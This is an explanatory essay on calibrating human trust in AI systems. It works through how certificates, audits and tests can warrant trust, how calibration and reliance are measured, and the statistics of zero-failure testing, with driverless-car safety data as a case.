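# Calibrated trust in AI systems: what outside evidence and certification can do

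## Trust, trustworthiness and outside evidence

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is calibrated when people trust it as much as it deserves. Doctors, pilots, loan officers and ordinary users of chatbots depend on systems whose workings they cannot follow, and most of them cannot check how good those systems are. Governments, standards bodies, auditors and companies have proposed to make up for this by supplying outside evidence in the form of test reports, audits, certificates and labels. How far such evidence can bring people's trust into line with what a system can do is a question for psychology, engineering, economics and law. Answering it also requires distinguishing a few terms that people often use interchangeably.

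Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to read chest scans for signs of lung cancer. Several vendors sell one, but they keep their models and training data private, so the hospital cannot inspect them. Even with full access, nobody on the staff could tell from examining a large neural network how many tumours it would miss. The hospital still has to choose a product or do without, and its patients will bear the consequences of a bad choice.

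### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would harm them. This definition comes from research on organisations. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004), though they treat trust as an attitude that leads to this willingness. On both accounts, trust is a state of mind and requires something to be at stake. So a radiologist who is already sure of a diagnosis and glances at the machine's answer out of curiosity is not trusting the machine.

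Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine, since real trust presupposes good will or a sense of obligation from the trusted party. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) grant that this may be right as philosophy but point out that people talk and act as if they can trust machines. Participants in one experiment thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". For the hospital's purposes, it is enough that its staff can be more or less willing to depend on the product.

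Reliance is acting on a system's output. An observer can see reliance but not trust, and people have one without the other more often than one might expect. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. One radiologist may accept the system's verdicts with little faith in them because forty scans are waiting, while another may think highly of the system but never open it because it takes too long to load. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about as much after advice from either. A hospital that counts how often its doctors follow the system is therefore measuring reliance and can only guess how much they trust it.

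Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it does what people rely on it to do under the conditions of its use. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, express this in terms of contracts, meaning any explicit or implicit commitments that the user expects the system to keep. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A product may keep one contract and break another. For example, it may find at least as many tumours as a hospital's own radiologists do, but do worse on women's scans than on men's. Whether a system keeps a contract also depends on the conditions of use. A medical classifier can do well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on those with unusual features, so a product that performs well at a university clinic may perform poorly in a hospital with older scanners and different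 patients.

An average score can mislead users about what they can depend on. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that its errors cluster in one recognisable group of cases, the user has a fair idea when to believe it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

### Misuse and disuse

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See came to the idea through accidents in which people trusted automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Trusting automation too little is also a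 failure, though it gets less news coverage. When paper mills installed automated controllers, some operators rejected them and lost part of the benefit.

Lee and See take two terms for these failures from the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation that does not merit it, usually without noticing that one has broken an assumption behind its design. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have done the job. For a single output, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, ignoring it when it is right. A radiologist who misses a tumour because she cleared a scan the system had not flagged has over-relied on it, while one who dismisses a correct flag has under-relied.

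Both failures depend in part on how well trust matches capability. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the system's capability along one axis and the person's trust up the other. On the diagonal trust is calibrated; above it lies overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it trust falls short, which leads to disuse. (Turning the picture into a number is harder than it looks, because trust and capability have no common unit.)

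Trust can be right on average and still have poor resolution. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how strongly a person's trust changes when trustworthiness changes. If the scan readers on the market range from excellent to useless and the hospital's committee rates them all between "decent" and "good", its resolution is poor, and it will choose badly even if its average rating is fair. Lee and See also consider how specific trust is. One overall opinion of a product cannot capture differences between tasks or over time. For example, a doctor might rightly trust the product on large tumours but not on small ones, or trust it less in the weeks after a software update.

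### The attractive logo

A person's trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Jacovi and Miller hold that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change the person's trust. They propose testing this in experiments by measuring trust, making the system worse or better, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

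Suppose the hospital's purchasing manager picks a vendor because its logo looks professional. The product happens to be excellent, and the manager's confidence matches its quality, so the trust is calibrated by the definition above. But the manager would be just as confident if the same logo were on a product that missed half the tumours, so the trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and Miller accept this result. They note that a trustworthy system can attract unwarranted trust, and that it will not fail the person who holds that trust. The hospital could still be harmed by its next purchase, or by an update that makes this product worse, because the manager's trust does not depend on how well the product works.

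A logo can carry some information about the quality of a model. In Jacovi and Miller's example of a polished interface, a company with a large budget can afford both good design and a good model, so the two tend to appear together. A manager who chose by logo might therefore do slightly better than chance. That advantage would last only until weaker vendors hired designers, which costs far less than building a better model.

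A certification mark is also a picture on a box, but it differs from the logo if a worse product would not have received it. In that case, the product's quality causes the mark and the mark causes the manager's trust, so the trust is warranted even though the manager knows nothing about neural networks. Jacovi and Miller state this requirement in terms of evaluation, saying that a test deserves trust to the degree that only systems able to keep the contract can pass it. A mark that any paying vendor can obtain fails this requirement.

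### Why low public trust may be reasonable

Distrust, likewise, is warranted when a system's lack of trustworthiness causes it. Low trust in opinion surveys about AI is therefore not necessarily a deficit to repair, though commentators often treat it as one. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that only 46% were willing to trust AI, though 66% used it with some regularity (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). YouGov (2026) found in February 2026 that 58% of US adults trusted AI not much or not at all, while 63% had used it.

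These figures don't show that trust is too low, because calibration compares trust with trustworthiness and the surveys measure only trust. There is also no single level of trustworthiness to compare the answers with, since "AI" covers scan readers, chatbots and software that ranks job applicants. People do distinguish between kinds of AI when asked. Everett and colleagues report that respondents in a large global survey trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for human resources. The gap between use and trust is not a contradiction either, since someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday but refuses to use it for a diagnosis could be showing excellent judgement.

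A low trust score may also mean that people don't know enough to judge. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 participants watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on the most common trust questionnaire in the field. The questionnaire was designed to measure a single quantity, but the answers fitted two better, one for trust and one for distrust. On that view, a person can lack trust without distrusting, which is roughly the hospital's position before it learns anything about the products. Without evidence, it is sensible for the hospital not to depend on an unknown scan reader. If the product is good, the hospital loses something by its caution. The remedy is to give it a reason to change its mind about that product, because a campaign to raise trust in AI generally would also raise its opinion of bad products.

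### Evidence from the system and evidence from others

Some reasons for trusting a system come from the system itself. It may show which part of a medical scan led to its conclusion, or attach a confidence score, and over months of use a doctor learns where it errs. Research on calibrating trust has mostly dealt with this kind of evidence. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and kept the 96 that compared people's trust with the system's actual or stated capability, leaving out studies that only tried to raise trust. They sort the interventions by timing. Before use, researchers gave people information about reliability or a training phase; during use, they showed warnings, confidence levels and explanations; afterwards, they gave feedback on performance. The list does not include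 audits or certificates. It also does not separate information by source, so a reliability figure given before first use falls into the same category whether it comes from the vendor or an independent laboratory.

People generally can tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, but in some studies they overrated the poor systems and underrated the good ones. Confidence displays and reliability updates often helped, though they sometimes added to the workload. Explanations helped in some experiments and had no effect in others. It is uncertain how much of this applies to hospitals, because only two of the 96 papers concerned medicine and none of the studies took place in the field.

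The hospital has more specific difficulties with evidence from the system. It gains experience with the system mostly after buying it, and only slowly, since a missed tumour may not be discovered for months. Jacovi and Miller point out that an explanation helps only a reader who already has some idea of what good reasoning about the problem looks like, which a radiologist has but a purchasing manager does not. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, also warn that users can take a mental shortcut and assume a system is capable because it explains itself, without weighing what the explanation contains.

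Outside evidence is information about a system that comes from a source other than the system or its developer. Liao and Sundar's examples of evidence from beyond the model include other users' reviews, audit trails and regulators' findings. For a hospital's scan reader, outside evidence would include a neighbouring hospital's record with the same reader and an independent laboratory's test.

A product's reputation can support warranted trust if it rises and falls with the number of tumours the product finds, but not if it rises with the advertising budget. Wischnewski and colleagues class reputation with human-like appearance as a source of unwarranted trust, because neither makes a system more reliable. This seems to reverse the condition set by Jacovi and Miller, who require that trustworthiness affect trust. Trustworthiness can do so through a sign that has no effect on the system, just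 as a thermometer shows a room's temperature without warming the room.

Readers can misjudge outside evidence too. Liao and Sundar expect a certification mark to trigger another shortcut, deference to authority, and experiments with labels can show how often it does. They accept that people need shortcuts, since nobody can examine everything, and ask whether a given shortcut has a sound basis. For a mark to provide one, whoever displays it must use it truthfully, and it must reflect a quality of the system that matters and lead its actual readers to a well-calibrated judgement. They also favour signs that take the vendor real time and effort, on the theory that a signal stays reliable when those who lack the quality would find it too hard to fake.

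### From the system to the reader

Outside evidence about a scan reader goes through several steps before it reaches the hospital committee that buys the product. The process starts with the system and its actual strengths and faults. Somebody gathers evidence about the system, such as results on a set of test scans, records from hospitals already using it, or documents on how the vendor trained it. An assessor, meaning any outside body that tests, audits or certifies, examines that evidence and reaches a judgement. The assessor or the vendor then publishes a statement, which may be two hundred pages long or just a single mark. The reader of that statement, here the hospital's committee, then decides how much to trust the product.

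The committee's trust is warranted only if a difference in the system would change the result of each later step. The test scans may come from newer machines than the hospital owns, so the tests miss a fault that matters there. The assessor may see the fault but play it down to keep the vendor as a client. The report may describe the fault, but the certificate may omit it and the committee may read only the certificate. Even if everyone else does their work properly, trust is misplaced if a committee member takes a certificate for data security as proof that the product finds tumours.

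Four terms for this work have overlapping uses in ordinary speech:

- **Assurance** is the work of gathering evidence about a system or company and reporting how far a claim about it is justified.
- An **audit** is an examination of a system or company against stated claims or criteria.
- A **certificate** is an assessor's statement that a named thing met a named standard at a given time.
- **Accreditation** is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial.

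Accreditation exists because the hospital usually cannot judge the assessor any better than it can judge the software. Jacovi and Miller accept that an expert's opinion can give a non-expert grounds for trusting a system "by proxy", but they add that why the expert should be believed is a question about trust between people. In other professions, people can trust an expert without knowing the individual. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom the public trusts because anyone in that role must meet educational and regulatory requirements.

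## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

To find out whether a certificate improves calibration, researchers have to compare people's trust in a system with how well the system performs. Some ask people how much they trust the system and compare the answers with its accuracy. Others observe which of its outputs people follow. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same certificate, and each has several versions.

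### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can be nearly right on average and still have poor resolution or poor specificity. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how closely trust is tied to a particular function or period.

Suppose a radiologist has used three AI scan readers that are right on 95%, 80% and 60% of scans. The hospital measures her trust by asking what percentage of scans she expects each product to get right. She answers 85%, 80% and 75%. Her average answer is 80% and the products' average accuracy is 78.3%, so on average she is less than two points too trusting. But she underrates the best product by ten points and overrates the worst by fifteen.

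The slope of her trust on accuracy shows the problem. The three scan readers differ from their average accuracy by 16.7, 1.7 and −18.3 points, and her ratings differ from their average by 5, 0 and −5. Multiplying each accuracy difference by the matching rating difference and adding the results gives 175. Dividing that by the sum of the squared accuracy differences, about 617, gives a slope of 0.28. Her trust rises by less than three points when accuracy rises by ten, whereas perfectly calibrated trust would also rise by ten, a slope of 1. She would still choose the best scan reader if all three cost the same, but a modest discount might persuade her to choose the worst.

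The radiologist would count as well calibrated by the measures used in many published studies. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often compare people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in an unreliable one, and count trust as calibrated if the reliable system gets the higher rating. She passes that test. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that the method is purely relative, so it cannot reveal that people overrate the weaker system or both systems. Other studies use the correlation between trust and capability. Hers is above 0.99 because her ratings fall close to a straight line, and correlation ignores how steep that line is. A few researchers measure "trust sensitivity", how far trust moves when reliability changes, which is close to the slope. They warn that a very sensitive person may overreact, which would appear here as a slope above 1.

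A single rating for each product also hides a lack of specificity. Suppose the middle product is right on 95% of scans with large tumours and 65% of scans with small ones, and the hospital sees equal numbers of both. Her rating of 80 matches the product's overall accuracy, but it is 15 points too low for scans with large tumours and 15 points too high for scans with small ones.

Asking people for a system's expected accuracy as a percentage gives trust and accuracy a common unit, but it measures a belief, whereas Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs. The radiologist could expect a product to be right 95% of the time and still be unwilling to depend on it, because the other 5% may include missed cancers.

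### Following advice after a disagreement

Measures of behaviour avoid the problem of units. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice and then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two ratios for this set-up:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person adopts the advice.
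- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the original answer.

Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, while someone who never follows it scores 0 on AI reliance and 1 on self-reliance. To score 1 on both, a person has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

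In a hypothetical example, the radiologist and a scan reader disagree on 40 scans, and each is right on 20. At first her ratios are 0.75 and 0.40, because she accepts 15 of the 20 good corrections and resists 8 of the 20 bad ones. After the vendor puts a certification label on the product, she accepts 18 good corrections and resists only 4 bad ones, so her ratios move to 0.90 and 0.20. She now gives way in 34 of the 40 disagreements, up from 27, and would probably say that she trusts the product more. But she also follows 16 of the 20 wrong outputs, up from 12, so her over-reliance has risen from 60% to 80%. A study that recorded only trust, or only how often she switched, would miss this and report that the label worked.

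Whether the label improves her decisions depends on how often the product is right when they disagree. On these 40 scans, she gets 22 right answers instead of 23. If the product were right in 80 out of 100 disagreements, the same change in her behaviour would raise her right answers from 68 to 76. The label helps if the product is right in more than four disagreements for every three in which she is right. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital would probably consider a missed tumour worse than a false alarm.

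The two ratios have also diverged in a real experiment, though in the other direction. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 participants classified images with an AI's help, and some of them saw explanations alongside its confidence scores. The explanations made people better at keeping their correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong, but worse at accepting correct advice when they had made a mistake.

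### Readiness to follow and the ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a person might follow more good advice. She may have become better at recognising it, or more willing to follow advice of any kind.

The method uses the hit rate H, which is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of wrong advice that she follows. A function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Her ability to tell right advice from wrong is d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is zero if she follows both equally often. The criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures her general readiness to follow advice, and it is negative if she is inclined to follow.

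Before the label, when the radiologist disagreed with the product, she followed 75% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0.42 and a c of −0.46. With the label, she followed 90% and 80%, which gives a d′ of 0.44 and a c of −1.06. Her ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) hardly changed, but she became much more willing to follow advice of either kind (c). This is as expected, because the label carries the same information for every scan and so can't help her pick out the scans on which the product is wrong. It could still help the hospital choose between products.

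A general warning has the same limitation as a general endorsement. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), psychologists at Paderborn University had 131 people classify images, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Before the task with advice, one group read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, while the other read a more neutral description.

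The psychologists used d′ slightly differently from the calculation above, to measure how well people classified the images, and compared each person's score with and without advice. Someone who could spot bad advice would gain from right advice and lose nothing from wrong advice. But wrong advice lowered scores considerably in both groups, by 0.68 in the neutral group and 0.64 in the cautious one, a difference small enough to be chance. Right advice raised scores by about 1.5 and 1.4 respectively. If the warning had any effect, it made people slightly less willing to follow good advice. However, it appeared only before the task, and the psychologists cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance.

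### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers don't agree on which behaviour counts as appropriate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, narrowed 729 search results down to 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found three views among them. Ten experiments took the traditional view, which asks whether people end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two took the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person does good or harm. The views classify the eight possible sequences of answers as follows:

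| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
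| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The top row describes a tumour that both the radiologist and the machine miss. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, although she would have missed the tumour without the machine. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because you can't tell from agreement whether a person judged the advice or happened to share its answer. That makes sense for measuring how advice changes decisions. But the tumours that both miss matter a great deal to the hospital, and a product that misses the same tumours as its doctors could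 score well on both ratios. The vocabulary has also become confusing. In the fourth row, a doctor who corrects her mistake on good advice displays "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

Studies that report over-reliance can calculate it differently. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right first answers that people change to wrong ones on the machine's advice, divided by all initial disagreements. Other researchers divide only by the disagreements in which the machine was wrong. Before the label, the radiologist initially disagreed with the machine in 40 cases. The machine was wrong in 20 of them, and she followed its advice in 12 of those 20, so her over-reliance was 30% by the first definition and 60% by the second. Readers who compare two studies of labels need to check which denominator each study uses.

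The experimental procedure may affect the results. Twenty of the 22 experiments made at least some participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice, because the ratios require a first answer. But Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" among the methods that improve reliance, and committing first is a standard form of it. Doctors whose software shows the machine's verdict together with the scan may therefore over-rely more than such experiments suggest. Most participants in these studies were also crowd workers with no expertise in the task, and seven studies used a simulated AI. The measures also require answers that are clearly right or wrong, so they suit tumour detection better than a chatbot's draft of a letter.

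### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Questionnaires are cheaper than experiments, and surveys of public trust depend on them. But Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may rate a system highly because it usually agrees with her, which does not show whether she would notice its errors.

Questionnaire scores also can't be compared directly with a system's accuracy. The most common trust questionnaire in AI research asks people to rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, and nobody can say what average rating would be right for an AI system that reads scans with 80% accuracy. Such a questionnaire can therefore show that a label raised trust, but not that trust is now too high.

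The average score also probably doesn't measure a single attitude. Seven of the twelve statements express trust and five express distrust, and many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all twelve. When Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire, trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so they were clearly related but well short of exact opposites. A doctor who relies on a scan reader and double-checks it might score high on both, and averaging would put her in the middle of the scale, beside a colleague with no opinion. Scoring trust and distrust separately fitted the data better, but still missed one of the three thresholds for statistical fit that the researchers used to judge it. They also cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the wording of validated trust questionnaires, and say that researchers rarely check whether the altered version still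 works.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could check each one themselves or hand it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out the ideal number of images to hand over for an aid of known reliability. In one example, handing over 18 counted as too much trust and 10 as too little. But a participant might hand over 18 images to save effort rather than because they trusted the aid too much.

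People who report more trust in an AI sometimes also rely on it more. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave participants 30 questions, revealing the right answer after each one and then asking for a trust rating from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. After giving a higher rating, participants were more likely to switch to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, and they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations exaggerate how well one rating predicts one decision, because the researchers grouped the decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most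 of the scatter. The researchers also tried to infer trust from records of the interactions, but could not do so accurately.

In the Paderborn experiment, people who reported more trust also accepted more advice, but when the advice got worse, their reported trust fell without any lasting change in how they used the advice. They performed the same after the bad period as before it. The timing of the questions may partly explain why this result differs from Srinivasan and Thomason's, since they asked about trust just before each new decision, while the Paderborn psychologists asked five times in 216 images. It is safest for a study of certificates to record both reported trust and use of advice, and to ask about trust in the particular product close to the moment of use.

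### Telling lay users about a model's limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI (XAI), compares a general trust questionnaire with ratings of individual cases. The researchers recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom, in a sample designed to represent the population. They showed each person 15 images of skin lesions with an AI's assessment, which included a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The most accurate tenth of participants earned a bonus, which rewarded good estimates without favouring high or low trust. Participants also answered a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the task.

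Before they began, participants received one of five introductions. One gave no example predictions. Three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The fifth gave one of each and also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference to trust. Disclosing the limitation made a difference only in comparison with the introduction without examples, where it surprisingly raised people's trust in individual predictions by about six points. People may have taken candour as a sign of quality, or the extra information may have made the system seem more familiar; the experiment cannot separate these explanations. On the 30-item questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers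 controlled for people's general inclination to trust AI and their prior knowledge, so anyone using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the disclosure had no effect.

Higher trust is better calibrated only if trust was too low before. Whether it was too low here depends on the measure of performance, since the same rating can be too high by one measure and too low by another. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures, including recall (the share of real melanomas that the AI caught) and the accuracy that each participant had experienced. Trust in individual predictions averaged 70 and was closest to experienced accuracy, but the researchers suspect that this match was a coincidence. A patient who fears a missed cancer might reasonably care more about recall.

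Calibration did not improve with experience over the 15 cases. The researchers had divided the images into five sets on which the AI performed differently. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but part of the 31% comes from how the gap is calculated. Because the AI's performance differed between sets, the gap would too, even if everyone gave the same trust rating. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed the differences but responded weakly, so their resolution, in the sense used in the earlier example, was probably poor.

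Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), which suggests they drew little distinction between the three. That gives some support to using expected accuracy as a stand-in for trust, at least among lay people with nothing at stake. The participants had no lesions of their own to worry about and made no treatment decisions, so the study cannot show whether disclosure would change what a worried patient does.

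### Scoring assessors as forecasters

The same ideas apply to the people who supply outside evidence. An assessor who says that a scan reader is 95% likely to meet a standard in use is making a forecast that others can check against what happens. Suppose the assessor gives that rating to 200 systems and 170 of them go on to meet the standard. That is a success rate of 85%, so the assessor is overconfident by ten points. If the 200 cases are independent, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. It would be plausible if the assessor had rated only 20 systems and 17 had met the standard, because a perfectly calibrated assessor would do that badly or worse about one time in thirteen.

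When an assessor uses a range of probabilities, one can group the forecasts by stated confidence and compare that confidence with each group's success rate. Srinivasan and Thomason used this kind of comparison to describe the two simulated advisers in their experiments. One adviser's stated confidence matched its accuracy, while the other was overconfident.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

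Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the system met the standard and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The overconfident assessor scores 0.0025 on each of the 170 successes and 0.9025 on each of the 30 failures, for an average of 0.1375.

If the assessor had said 85% every time, the score would have been 0.1275. That assessor would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a hospital choose between products, because every vendor would get the same number. A more discerning assessor might give 160 of the systems a 95% chance, of which 152 succeed, and the other 40 a 45% chance, of which 18 succeed. The total is still 170, but the score falls to 0.0875. A hospital can deal with overconfidence more easily than with a failure to distinguish between products. If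 it knows the assessor's record, it can read "95%" as "85%", but it can't recover differences that the assessor never reported.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the cases are. An assessor who accepts only established vendors with excellent products will score well without much skill, so assessors can be compared fairly only if they rate the same systems or equally difficult ones.

Scoring certifiers of AI systems this way would be difficult if their certificates record only a pass, because a pass gives no probability. One could still count how many certified systems later met the standard. Somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as failure and follow the systems after certification. Systems that the assessor rejected may never be used in a hospital, so nobody would learn whether the rejection was right. It is unclear whether anyone has scored AI certifiers like this. The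 reviews by Wischnewski and colleagues and by Raees and Papangelis cannot settle the question, because both collected experiments on the users of AI systems, not their assessors.

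## What tests can show about an AI system

An assessor who gives a scan reader a 95% chance of meeting a standard usually bases that figure on a test. The assessor runs the product on cases with known answers and counts its mistakes. This works well when mistakes are common. If a product misses 30 tumours in 300 scans that each contain one, its miss rate is 10%, give or take about 3.4 points. Rare failures are harder to measure because a test of that size will probably contain none, and the assessor then has to decide how much to infer from a clean result.

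### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on any given case with probability p, and the cases are independent. It gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failure would be a remarkable coincidence. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely, so the highest value they still allow is the solution of

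(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, is about 3/n. The approximation sets this limit a little too high when n is small. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) uses the example of ten tests without a failure, where the rule gives a limit of 30% and the exact equation gives 26%.

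The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The chance that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor knew about the system beforehand.

To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the relevant probability is that of seeing at most one:

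(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Solving this numerically gives np of about 4.74, so the assessor needs about 47,000 tests. With two failures, the assessor needs about 63,000. The assessor should choose the number of tests in advance. One who plans 30,000 tests and extends to 47,000 only after seeing a failure will pass a system right at the limit 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A good system can easily fail such a test. One that fails once in 20,000 cases is twice as good as the standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. Even a system ten times better than required would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

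The test cases also have to be ones in which the failure could occur. A scan reader can miss a tumour only if there is one, so if one scan in a hundred shows cancer, a laboratory would need three million scans to find 30,000 cancers. Experts then have to label the scans, which is so slow and expensive that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends combining real cases with simulated ones. Engineers can sometimes run fewer tests by making more assumptions. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites a claim that 14 runs can demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The equation above would require 22, so the smaller number must rest on further assumptions about how the equipment fails.

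### Driverless cars as a hard case

Fatal car crashes are so rare per mile that they are difficult to test for. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a test and calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. They would have to drive 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

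Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take even more driving, 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release. They were more optimistic about testing for injuries if the cars turned out to be much safer than people, because injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths.

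Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) published a safety record of 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. Waymo compares the number of its cars involved in crashes with a benchmark for human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
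| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58, a difference far too large to be luck. Waymo considers its mileage too small to judge deaths and does not report them separately. The mileage now almost equals the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 rate.

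The comparison group is everyone driving passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. The group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows whether Waymo is better than typical driving, not whether it is as good as a sober and attentive driver. The comparison also cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Because people don't report many crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury", assuming that 32% of such crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

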